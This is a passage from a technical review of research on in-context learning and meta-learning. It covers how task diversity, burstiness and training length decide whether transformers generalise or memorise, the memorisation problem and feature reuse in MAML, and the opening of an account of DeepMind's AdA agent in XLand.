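Lu and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers with softmax attention and the usual additional layers. As the ratio of training tasks to weights per task increased, the gap between new and training tasks shrank in much the same way for tasks with 20, 40 and 80 weights. The gap approached zero at a ratio somewhat below 1, so these transformers needed slightly fewer tasks than the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the error peaks when the number of training sequences roughly equals the number of entries in $\Gamma$. In these transformers, the number of sequences at which the error peaked grew roughly with the square of the number of weights, as predicted. Lu and colleagues doubt that such a peak would appear in large language models, which rarely see the same data twice.

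Raventós and colleagues also found that the threshold grows in proportion to the number of weights, but they put it at about 2,000 tasks per weight instead of one. Much of this difference comes from what the two groups measured. Lu and colleagues looked for the number of tasks at which the gap in error closes, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the number at which further training stops making the transformer more like the memorising predictor, which linear attention cannot represent.

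For the pool of +1 and −1, for example, the memorising predictor is a tanh function of the evidence $s$, but linear attention can only multiply $s$ by a constant. The constant with the lowest training error is $1/(n+0.25)$, which gives exactly ridge regression. Linear attention trained on only these two tasks would therefore estimate the new weight of 0.5 correctly. It would generalise because it cannot memorise, whereas a full transformer can learn to do either.

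Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel machines that can represent both predictors. A kernel machine fits a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. Turnbull and Simon expanded the memorising predictor into terms of increasing complexity. The simplest terms depend only on the mean and covariance of the tasks in the pool, and together they come close to ridge regression. The more complex terms depend on finer statistics, such as skewness (how lopsided the pool is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Kernel machines learn the simple terms first, so they generalise before they memorise. In a large random pool, the finer statistics are close to those of a normal distribution, so the complex terms add little.

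On this account, a small pool with the right statistics should do as well as a large one. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks with three weights each. They chose the tasks so that the weight vectors had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion training sequences.

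They then trained 12-layer transformers on three pools of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different amounts of kurtosis. All three transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on an ordinary random pool began to memorise first, the one trained on a pool with reduced kurtosis began later, and the one trained on a pool with no kurtosis did not begin during the run. Because the pools were the same size, this is good evidence that a large pool helps at least partly because it resembles the distribution it came from.

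It also changes how to interpret the threshold. Turnbull and Simon regard generalisation as a form of underfitting that would end with enough training, while Raventós and colleagues argue that underfitting alone does not explain their transition. The two sets of experiments do not settle the disagreement, because memorising a pool of 32,768 tasks may take far longer than anyone has trained. Raventós and colleagues also report that, with a large enough pool, transformers learned the best predictor for tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. So a transformer can apparently learn more about a distribution's shape than its mean and covariance without memorising the individual tasks.

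Other solvable models suggest that the effect of diversity is not limited to linear tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* derives a diversity threshold for a model of documents built from a limited set of topics. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) studied tasks in which the target is a non-linear function of a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. They compared a network that applies a fixed non-linear transformation before linear attention with one that applies a learned transformation after it. In both, a larger pool of tasks narrowed the gap between training tasks and new ones. But to capture a component of degree $k$, the network with the fixed transformation needs on the order of $d^k$ examples in its context, while the other needs only about $d$. For a cubic component and 20 inputs, that means thousands of examples rather than tens, so results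 from one simple architecture are a poor guide to how many examples another will need in its context.

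## In-context learning that appears during training and later fades

Some of the small transformers in Raventós and colleagues' experiments came close to ridge regression early in training and later shifted towards memorisation. Image classifiers can go through the same reversal if every kind of image keeps its label throughout training. Such a network can label a new image by copying the label of a similar image earlier in the sequence (in-context learning) or by recalling a label stored in its weights (in-weights learning). Both give the right answer in training, so you can't tell from the training loss which one the network uses.

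### Which data favour each strategy

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this choice with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. In each sequence, a 12-layer transformer received eight labelled drawings and had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, whereas Kirsch and colleagues had shuffled the labels for every task.

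In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the character in the ninth drawing also appeared three times among the examples. Another character also appeared three times, so the network could not just choose the most common label. The other sequences contained random characters, so their examples rarely helped.

Two tests separate the strategies. The in-context test randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two characters that were absent from training. Stored labels don't help, and guessing is right half the time. In the in-weights test, all nine characters are different and have their usual labels, so the network can only succeed by recalling the ninth character's label.

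As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning became stronger and in-weights learning weaker. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect. This is only partly because each character appears less often when there are more of them. Even after equal exposure to each character, the network with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorise labels. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and a large number of characters.

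In-context learning was also stronger when each character had several possible labels, with one chosen at random for each sequence. Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that more variation among the drawings of a character strengthened it as well. This variation made both in-context learning and memorisation harder, but it hampered memorisation more.

In most of these experiments, a network learned one strategy at the expense of the other. It kept both when some characters were much more common than others, with frequencies proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{s}$ (Zipf's law). With $s = 1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the network recalled the labels of the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. With equal frequencies it learned only to use the context, and with a much steeper distribution it lost the ability to do so.

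Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on the in-context test. Chan and colleagues gave them as many weights as the transformer, but Kirsch and colleagues' results suggest that memory size matters more.

### What happens when training continues

Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps and saw in-context learning decline in some runs with fewer bursty sequences, where copying a label from the context often couldn't work. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used only bursty sequences, so that copying always worked, and trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked and then fell, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout. The earlier runs with these settings had stopped before the peak.

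The network had ample opportunity to store the image labels, because all the sequences draw on the same 32,000 images and each image appears about 450,000 times in the longest runs. It was not memorising whole sequences, since more than $10^{27}$ are possible and 50 million steps with 32 sequences each use only 1.6 billion of them.

Training can replace in-context learning even when it already gives the right answer. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because copying a label from the context remains slightly imprecise, since attention always spreads some of its weight over irrelevant items. The loss depends on how much probability the network gives the correct label, so storing the answer in the weights can still reduce the loss after accuracy has reached 100%.

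Several changes altered the speed of the decline:

- More characters led to a higher peak and a slower decline. A set of 12,800 characters with 20 images each did better than one of 1,600 characters with 160 images each, although both contained 256,000 images.
- Zipf's law with $s = 1$ delayed the peak and slowed the decline. With $s = 2$, in-context learning never appeared.
- Wider networks had higher peaks and slower declines, but deeper ones showed no consistent benefit.

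Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with the numerical representations of words from LLaMA, a family of language models. In-context learning did not always appear with these inputs, but whenever it did, it later faded.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A moderate amount stopped the decline for as long as the runs lasted, but left little or no in-weights learning. With too much, in-context learning still faded, and in-weights learning did not replace it. Penalising only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a transformer's stored knowledge, reduced fading, while penalising only the attention weights did not prevent it. This supports the view that in-context learning fades because stored answers displace it, not because long training damages it directly.

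### How the two strategies share a network

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network, a two-layer transformer, on sequences of two labelled drawings of characters and a third to label. They also tested it on sequences where the correct label appeared in the context but next to the wrong character. By the end of training, the network chose the correct label over the other one 98.7% of the time on this test. But when the correct label was missing from the context, it hardly did better than chance. The network had replaced in-context learning with stored knowledge of which label goes with which character, but it could use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the context.

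An altered-feedback test swaps the labels of two familiar characters. Early in training the network mostly gave the new label from the context, and by the end it gave the old one.

The two strategies share much of the same mechanism. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each drawing to the label that follows it. The second layer then finds the label whose drawing matches the new one and copies it. Later in training, the first layer no longer attaches this information and processes each label by itself. The second layer still finds a matching label and copies it, but the match now depends on associations stored in the weights. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, its behaviour barely changed, except in versions from the very start of training, so the change of strategy happens in the first layer.

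This sharing also helps in-context learning to appear. When labels were shuffled in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when it was given the second layer of a network that had finished training on fixed labels. Learning to use stored labels therefore builds a part that in-context learning also needs, which may be related to how a fixed label permutation ended the plateaus in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments. But a network that had already fully learned to use stored labels did not develop in-context learning when it was trained further on ordinary bursty sequences.

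Singh and colleagues captured these interactions in a small mathematical model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\|a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \mu\right)\|d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\|^2 + \lambda\|a \otimes d\|^2$$

The vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the parts that both strategies use, $a$ the part needed only for copying from the context, and $d$ the part needed only for stored labels. Stars mark the target values. The product $\otimes$ means that a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, because the first layer cannot do both jobs fully. The constant $\mu$ keeps the copying strategy from being perfect. In the simulation, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. Copying therefore develops first, and then $a$ returns to zero as $d$ is learned.

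If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy has no disadvantage and remains. To create this condition in a real transformer, the researchers made the matching drawing in the context identical to the one the network had to label, so copying no longer required matching two different drawings. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like the one in the 2023 experiments. Stored labels would have worked just as well as before, so this is strong evidence that fading depends on how well each strategy fits the data and not on the length of training alone.

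### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, explains fading and the effect of task diversity with a single formula. It treats the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising predictor $M$, which considers only the training tasks, and the generalising predictor $G$, which considers the whole distribution they came from:

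$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

The weight $p$ comes from applying Bayes' rule to the two predictors, as if training were a way of judging which is more credible. The quantity $\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

The first term is the evidence from the training data. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and $N$ is the number of training updates. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. But a neural network's loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, with the excess after $n$ updates proportional to $1/n^\alpha$. The sum of this excess over $N$ updates grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the evidence in the formula grows at this slower rate.

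The second term penalises complexity. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor's file grows with the pool of tasks, while the generalising predictor's does not. The exponent $\beta$ adjusts for how strongly complexity counts against a predictor in a transformer.

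As an invented example, suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\Delta L = 0.1$, and the complexity penalty is 20 for a small pool and 40 for a larger one.

| Training updates | Weight on memorising, small pool | Weight on memorising, larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 36,100 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 40,000 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 44,100 | 73% | under 0.01% |
| 90,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
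| 160,000 | over 99.99% | 50% |

With the small pool, the network first generalises and later memorises. After 90,000 updates, it generalises only with the larger, more diverse pool. On this account, the diversity threshold depends on when the experimenter stops training. Doubling the penalty makes the crossover four times later in this example. A larger pool can also reduce the advantage of memorising, and if $\Delta L$ halved as well, the crossover would come after 640,000 updates.

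Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification and predicting draws from an urn. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using networks from 11 training runs, and checked the predictions at other combinations of pool size and training length. The formula closely matched the network's outputs in both the fitted and held-out conditions. They repeated this for 72 combinations of task and network settings. The average $R^2$ (the share of variation the formula explains) was 0.97 in linear regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 in classification.

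As the formula predicts, the time until memorisation took over grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. For the largest task pools in this test, memorisation took over later than predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues link this delay to their schedule for lowering the learning rate, which had kept the networks closer to the formula earlier in training.

The formula describes a network's outputs but not how training produces them, so even such a good fit doesn't show that the network compares two hypotheses. File size is also a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to learn. Still, accurate predictions for held-out conditions are much better evidence than a fit to known points, and the fit got worse without the assumptions about complexity and slow evidence.

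The formula also explains the earlier remedies. If copying from the context fits the training data as well as stored labels do, $\Delta L$ is zero and no amount of training favours memorising. L2 regularisation plausibly increases the penalty for storing many answers. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward layers led to more memorisation, which they describe as a lower complexity penalty. In the 2023 image experiments, wider embeddings slowed the fading, so the effect of widening a network depends on which part is widened.

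In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with high diversity. This contradicts Raventós and colleagues, who had reported that above the diversity threshold, further training only brought the transformer closer to the generalising predictor. But if the pool is so large that the two predictors give almost the same answers, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the time to memorise can become infinite.

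### When the pool is too large to memorise

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs of a limit at a finite number of tasks. Each task is a Markov chain, which generates a random sequence of states using a table of probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table. A two-layer transformer can generalise by counting which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state, or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's stored table, as the memorising predictor does.

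They found that the network does the latter by averaging information about neighbouring states into one list of numbers, a task vector, which indicates the chain. When they moved the task vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network predicted the next state using the table of the chain the vector came from.

The experiments point to two thresholds with different causes. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them before it learned to count transitions. Which happens first depends on how fast two parts of the network learn, one that memorises and one that generalises. Slowing the part that generalises roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. Near 94 chains, networks trained with different random seeds either learned to generalise or didn't at all during the run, much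 like the split between explorers and non-explorers in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit.

With more chains the network generalised first and memorised later. The delay $\Delta\tau$ between the two grew with the number of chains $K$ approximately as

$$\Delta\tau \propto \frac{1}{(K^* - K)^2}, \qquad K^* \approx 7{,}000$$

By this formula, the delay is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. The delay becomes infinite at $K^*$, so Gibson and colleagues expect a network trained on more than $K^*$ chains to keep generalising however long training lasts. This is an extrapolation, since no finite run could confirm it. A separate estimate of $K^*$, based on the share of chains that the network memorised, was about 5,000.

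They attribute this upper limit to capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a task vector into predictions lowered the limit tenfold. Enlarging the part that first processes the pairs of states made almost no difference. The limit of 7,000 chains is therefore specific to this small network and this kind of task, and a larger network should be able to memorise more.

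These results help to settle the dispute between explanations based on learning speed, such as Nguyen and Reddy's, and those based on capacity, because each may be right about a different threshold. They do not settle whether generalisation can last forever. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no capacity limit, so it predicts that memorisation eventually replaces generalisation for any finite pool where memorising has even a slight advantage. The two accounts differ most for large pools, where testing them would take the longest training runs.

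### Whether large language models lose the ability

All these demonstrations of fading use small transformers and artificial data, in which the same labelled images or tasks recur many times. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models in their 2023 paper, and noted that nobody had documented fading in them. It is still unknown whether fading happens in these larger models.

Ordinary text has several properties that should help keep in-context learning from fading. It contains many rare words, and its word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which delayed fading in the image experiments. Names and phrases often recur exactly within a document, as the drawings did in the experiment where in-context learning persisted. More fundamentally, a language model reading a new story or program has no stored answer for a minor character's name or a variable's meaning, so it has to use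 the context to predict the text well. In the image experiments, a stored label was always available as an alternative to using the context.

However, most of these properties only delayed fading in the small experiments. Developers often train small language models on far more text than is most efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run. Singh and colleagues warn that such long training could erode in-context learning without anyone noticing, because the training loss would still improve.

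A complete loss of in-context learning seems unlikely for the reasons above, but a partial loss is plausible. A model might come to rely on stored answers for very common associations, even when the context contradicts them, and still learn unfamiliar ones from context. The networks trained on Zipf-distributed characters showed a similar split. Developers could look for this by running the swapped-label test on saved versions of a model from different stages of training and scoring common and rare items separately.

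## Few-shot learning by gradient steps: when adaptation adds nothing

Only the training loss made the transformers in the fading experiments use the examples in their context, so they could stop using them. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed MAML, a method with the use of examples built in. On each new task, it updates the network's weights with a few steps of ordinary gradient descent on the task's labelled examples. The outer loop learns only the starting weights for those steps.

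Each task $i$ has support examples, which the inner loop learns from, and query examples, which test the result. With one gradient step of size $\alpha$, the inner update is

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

and the outer loop looks for the starting weights $\theta$ that do best after this update:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

Since $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$, the outer gradient passes through the inner step, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that leaving these out barely changed accuracy.

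In one MAML experiment, each task was to fit a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase from a few points. Ordinary training on all the waves at once gave a poor starting point, because different waves have different values at the same input. The MAML network adapted well from as few as five points. It also kept improving with further gradient steps, although training had optimized its performance after only one.

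A MAML network therefore always has an inner loop, but the loop may not help. If the starting weights $\theta$ already fit the support examples of every training task, the gradient is close to zero and the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ are almost equal to $\theta$.

### When the input gives the answer away

The memorisation problem, named in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019), arises when the input alone determines the right answer across all the training tasks. In an invented example, each task is to tell two kinds of animal apart, using the labels 0 and 1.

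| Task | Fixed labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | cat 0, dog 1 | cat 1, dog 0 |
| Cats and cows | cat 0, cow 1 | cat 0, cow 1 |
| Horses and dogs | horse 0, dog 1 | horse 0, dog 1 |
| Horses and cows | horse 0, cow 1 | horse 1, cow 0 |

With fixed labels, a function that outputs 0 for cats and horses and 1 for dogs and cows solves all four tasks without any examples. But it gives no basis for deciding which label goes with which animal in a new task with goats and sheep. With shuffled labels, each animal is labelled 0 in half its tasks and 1 in the other half. A function that ignores the examples is right only half the time, and its average loss cannot fall below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). A network that uses one labelled cat and one labelled dog can bring the loss close to zero.

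Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all. Shuffling labels makes classification tasks mutually exclusive, but it is not always possible. For example, if each task is a patient and the system has to suggest a drug, the designer cannot shuffle which drugs treat which symptoms.

The main experiment used images of 65 objects on a table at random angles. The network had to predict how far each object was turned from its reference position, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each task used one object, with 15 support images and 15 query images. A network can memorise the reference positions of the 50 training objects, but a new object's reference position is arbitrary and can be inferred only from the support images.

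The table gives the mean squared error of MAML and a conditional neural process (CNP) on the 15 objects held back from training. A CNP compresses the examples into a summary and predicts from the summary and the new input.

| Method | Standard | With meta-regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |

If the angles are spread evenly over the scale, always answering 5 gives an error of 8.33, so the standard CNP did no better than a constant. MAML did somewhat better, probably because its gradient step still runs on a new object even if it contributed little in training. Training one network on all the objects and then fine-tuning it on the new one gave an error of 7.33.

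Meta-regularisation, the remedy, makes it costly to store answers in the weights. Yin and colleagues replaced each weight that the inner loop does not change with a random draw from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread the outer loop learns. They then added a penalty to the loss:

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta_\mu, \theta_\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The penalty grows as these distributions move away from a standard normal, which they must do to store precise information about the training objects. The weights that process the support examples are not penalised, so the network can reduce the loss with less penalty by using the examples than by memorising the objects. $\beta$ must be large enough to prevent memorisation but small enough that the network can still store what all the tasks have in common. Ordinary weight decay on all the weights reduced the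 CNP's error only to 6.86.

An earlier version of the remedy, which limited the information in the activations instead, sometimes failed. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network computed the answer from the image and then passed on only the answer, which takes very little information.

They also proved a bound on the error on new tasks. With $n$ training tasks and $K$ query examples in each, the error exceeds the training error by at most

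$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}} + \ln\tfrac{n(K+1)}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a loss between 0 and 1. This explains the form of the penalty but guarantees little in practice. With 50 tasks, 15 query examples and 95% confidence, the expression is already 0.9 when the penalty is zero. The evidence for the remedy is therefore the experiments.

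Those included two standard image benchmarks with the labels fixed instead of shuffled. On Omniglot, with 20 characters to tell apart and one example of each, MAML classified 99.2% of training images correctly before the inner loop ran. After the inner loop, it classified only 7.8% of images of new characters correctly. With meta-regularisation, accuracy before the inner loop fell to 5%, which is chance, and accuracy on new characters rose to 83.3%.

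With five examples of each character, standard MAML's results on new characters had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. In the angle experiment too, whether a network memorised or adapted depended partly on the random seed, much as in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit. The memorising networks had lower training error, so choosing the run with the best training score would have selected a network that memorised rather than one that adapted.

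Memorisation does not explain every failure, however. MAML adapted to each task using five examples per class from MiniImagenet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Before the inner loop, its accuracy was only 21%, about what guessing among five classes would give. The remedy still raised accuracy on new classes from 41.6% to 53.8%, so it must also help in some other way.

### Reused features or rapid learning

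Standard benchmarks shuffle the labels, so a network has to use the examples. It could change all its layers to suit the new classes, or keep the same features and change only how they map to labels. Finn and colleagues remarked that changing mainly the top layer could be enough if the features suited many tasks.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* by restricting which layers the inner loop could change. They distinguished the head (the final layer) from the body (all earlier layers). The table gives accuracy on MiniImagenet with five new classes.

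| What changes on a new task | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head only, restricted after training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only, restricted throughout (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No weights (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

For the last row, Raghu and colleagues removed the head after ANIL training. They classified each new image by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples, giving the most weight to the labels of the most similar ones. This did about as well as adapting the whole network by gradient descent. In ordinary MAML, the features also hardly changed during the inner loop. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a layer's outputs before and after the loop was above 0.9 for every layer of the body, but below 0.5 for the head.

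The network still needs the task's examples. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on MiniImagenet with no adaptation, and it got exactly 20%, which is chance. MAML with five gradient steps reached 62.4%. The network learns from the examples which label goes with which class, so this is not memorisation in Yin and colleagues' sense, but it recognises the classes by features that meta-training has already fixed.

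The inner loop also matters during meta-training, where adapting the head helps the network learn good features, even though those features then stay the same. Raghu and colleagues trained the body in several ways and tested the resulting features with the same comparison method. With five examples per class, features from MAML gave 61.5% accuracy, those from ordinary classification of all the training classes gave 54.4%, and those from an untrained network gave 43.2%. Training on all the tasks together without a separate head for each gave 34.2%, presumably because the shuffled labels contradicted one another.

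A more recent comparison also favours simulating adaptation during training. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) compares two ways to train a model that must adjust to a new session from a small calibration set. One trains the session-specific part jointly with the rest of the model, and the other adapts it in a MAML inner loop. With the same architecture and data, MAML was more accurate at every calibration set size.

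### Tasks that need new features

Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied mainly benchmark datasets. Features learned from 64 classes of photographs may suit 24 more classes of photographs but nothing else.

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reversed the restriction. Its inner loop changes only the body and leaves the head fixed, so the network has to move each class's features into the region that the head assigns to that class. The table gives accuracy with five classes and five examples of each.

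| Training data | Test data | MAML | Head only (ANIL) | Body only (BOIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet | MiniImagenet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| Car models | Car models | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| MiniImagenet | Bird species | 53.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Car models | MiniImagenet | 30.6% | 35.4% | 44.5% |

BOIL's advantage was largest for telling car models apart and for moving from cars to general photographs, where features learned in training should fit least well. But ANIL did slightly better on one benchmark with a single example per class. The settings also favored BOIL, though Oh and colleagues report that it still did best when each method used its own best settings. Even in BOIL, the early layers changed little, and most of the change happened in the later layers of the body.

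BOIL forces the features to change. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021), Miranda, Wang and Koyejo tested whether plain MAML would change them if the tasks required it. They built artificial regression tasks in which each target function was a random neural network whose early layers varied more between tasks than its final layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change in features was about 0.36 in one set of 200 such tasks and above 0.12 in all of the more than sixteen sets, compared with about 0.1 on MiniImagenet.

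This is good evidence that feature reuse in MAML depends on the benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the changes were useful, because they also appeared in networks that had overfitted to their training tasks. Freezing the body, as Raghu and colleagues did, would test their usefulness more directly.

### How varied the standard benchmarks are

Miranda and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure of how much a benchmark's tasks differ. They refit the head of a fixed network to each task and record how sensitive the predictions are to each of the network's weights. The diversity coefficient is the average distance between two tasks' lists of sensitivities, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was between 0.06 and 0.12 for MiniImagenet, depending on the network, and between 0.06 and 0.10 for CIFAR-FS, another popular benchmark.

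Because the head is refitted, renaming the labels should not change the coefficient. The coefficient therefore measures whether tasks need different features, while label shuffling determines whether they need different heads. Standard benchmarks shuffle the labels but use similar tasks, so adapting the head should be enough. On these benchmarks, MAML matched ordinary supervised training followed by fitting a new head, when both used the same architecture and optimiser and were trained to convergence.

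*Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) extends the comparison to more datasets. Ordinary pretraining did slightly better on datasets with low diversity. On datasets with high diversity, MAML did better in 18 comparisons and pretraining in 6.

More varied training tasks do not reliably improve meta-learning. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, found no benefit from more diversity across several methods, and training repeatedly on a handful of tasks worked about as well as sampling from all the available tasks. Setlur, Li and Smith (2020), in *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?*, reused the same support examples across tasks, which almost always improved performance. In *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023), more varied sampling brought limited gains overall but usually helped when the test images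 came from a different domain. One explanation is that varying the sampling within a benchmark adds little if the same features suit all its tasks.

How the tasks differ also matters. In *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) proved for a linear regression setting that MAML gains substantially over ordinary training only when gradient descent converges more slowly on some tasks than on others, and the solutions to these harder tasks lie close together and far from those of the easy ones.

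A model with one weight shows why. Suppose task $i$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}h_i(\theta - w_i)^2$, where $w_i$ is its best weight and a smaller $h_i$ makes it harder. After one gradient step, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h_i(1-\alpha h_i)^2(\theta - w_i)^2$$

If all tasks have the same $h$, the step multiplies every loss by the same factor, so MAML and ordinary training choose the same starting weight. Suppose instead that half the tasks are easy, with $h=1$ and $w=0$, and half are hard, with $h=0.1$ and $w=10$. With $\alpha=1$, one step solves an easy task from any starting weight, so MAML starts at 10 and has no loss on either kind of task after the step. Ordinary training starts at about 0.9, and after one step its loss on the hard tasks is still about 3.3. If the hard tasks' solutions were split evenly between 10 and −10, both methods would start at 0 and MAML would have no advantage.

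### A failure to generalise or the best strategy

Yin and colleagues treat a fixed solution as a failure. Lange and Sprekeler cite that work but state that they do not consider it a bug when a network ignores its input, because ignoring it can be optimal, as in their bandit task. The two judgments apply to different situations.

In the angle experiment, the network doesn't have to give up anything to get the support images, so a short lifetime can't justify ignoring them. The memorised function is right for the 50 training objects, including new images of them, but it fails because those objects are only a sample of the ones the network is meant to handle. The bandit agent that always takes the safe arm, by contrast, would have to give up reward to get evidence. The new bandits it meets in testing come from the same distribution, and its strategy is still the best one for them.

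Fixed behaviour can also be right when evidence takes no effort to obtain. If every object were a car and its angle were always measured from the position where its front faces the camera, the image alone would be enough to work out the angle of an unfamiliar car. Yin and colleagues allow for this by counting memorisation as a problem only when, for a given input, the correct answers depend on the support examples much more than the network's answers do.

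To tell whether a fixed solution is a failure or the best available, an experimenter can compare it with one that uses the evidence, on new tasks and with the same lifetime. Meta-regularisation more than halved MAML's error on new objects, so MAML's original fixed solution was a failure. When the lifetime is short enough, no exploring strategy beats the bandit agent's fixed choice.

A system that suggests drugs wastes available information if it ignores a patient's recorded responses to earlier ones. The same system may be right not to try an uncertain drug just to learn how the patient responds, if few treatments remain in which to use the result.

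## Reinforcement learning agents trained on very large sets of tasks

The tasks in standard few-shot image benchmarks vary so little that a network can use nearly the same features for all of them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) on a far more varied pool of 25 billion generated tasks and tested whether it could learn new ones by trial and error.

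### Worlds with hidden rules

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task combines a world, made up of terrain and objects, with a game, made up of a goal and a set of production rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The task generator can hide all or part of each rule from the agent.

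To make a game, the generator picks a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects it needs. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up a necessary object and make the goal unreachable for the rest of the trial, so an agent that triggers every rule it finds will often fail. The objects come in only a few shapes and colours, but the possible combinations give more than $10^{40}$ tasks.

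A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 of the agent's time steps. The world then returns to its starting state, but the agent's memory does not reset. In training, a lifetime consists of one to six trials of the same task, and the agent's inputs include the number of trials left. The agent earns reward for every frame in which its goal is satisfied, so an agent that discovers a rule in one trial can earn more in the next.

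### How the agent trained

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its activations from earlier steps, in this case the past 300 steps for each of six layers. Each layer also receives information from still earlier steps through the layer below it, so the agent can in principle use information from 1,800 steps back. This matches the longest lifetime in training, which is six trials of 300 steps.

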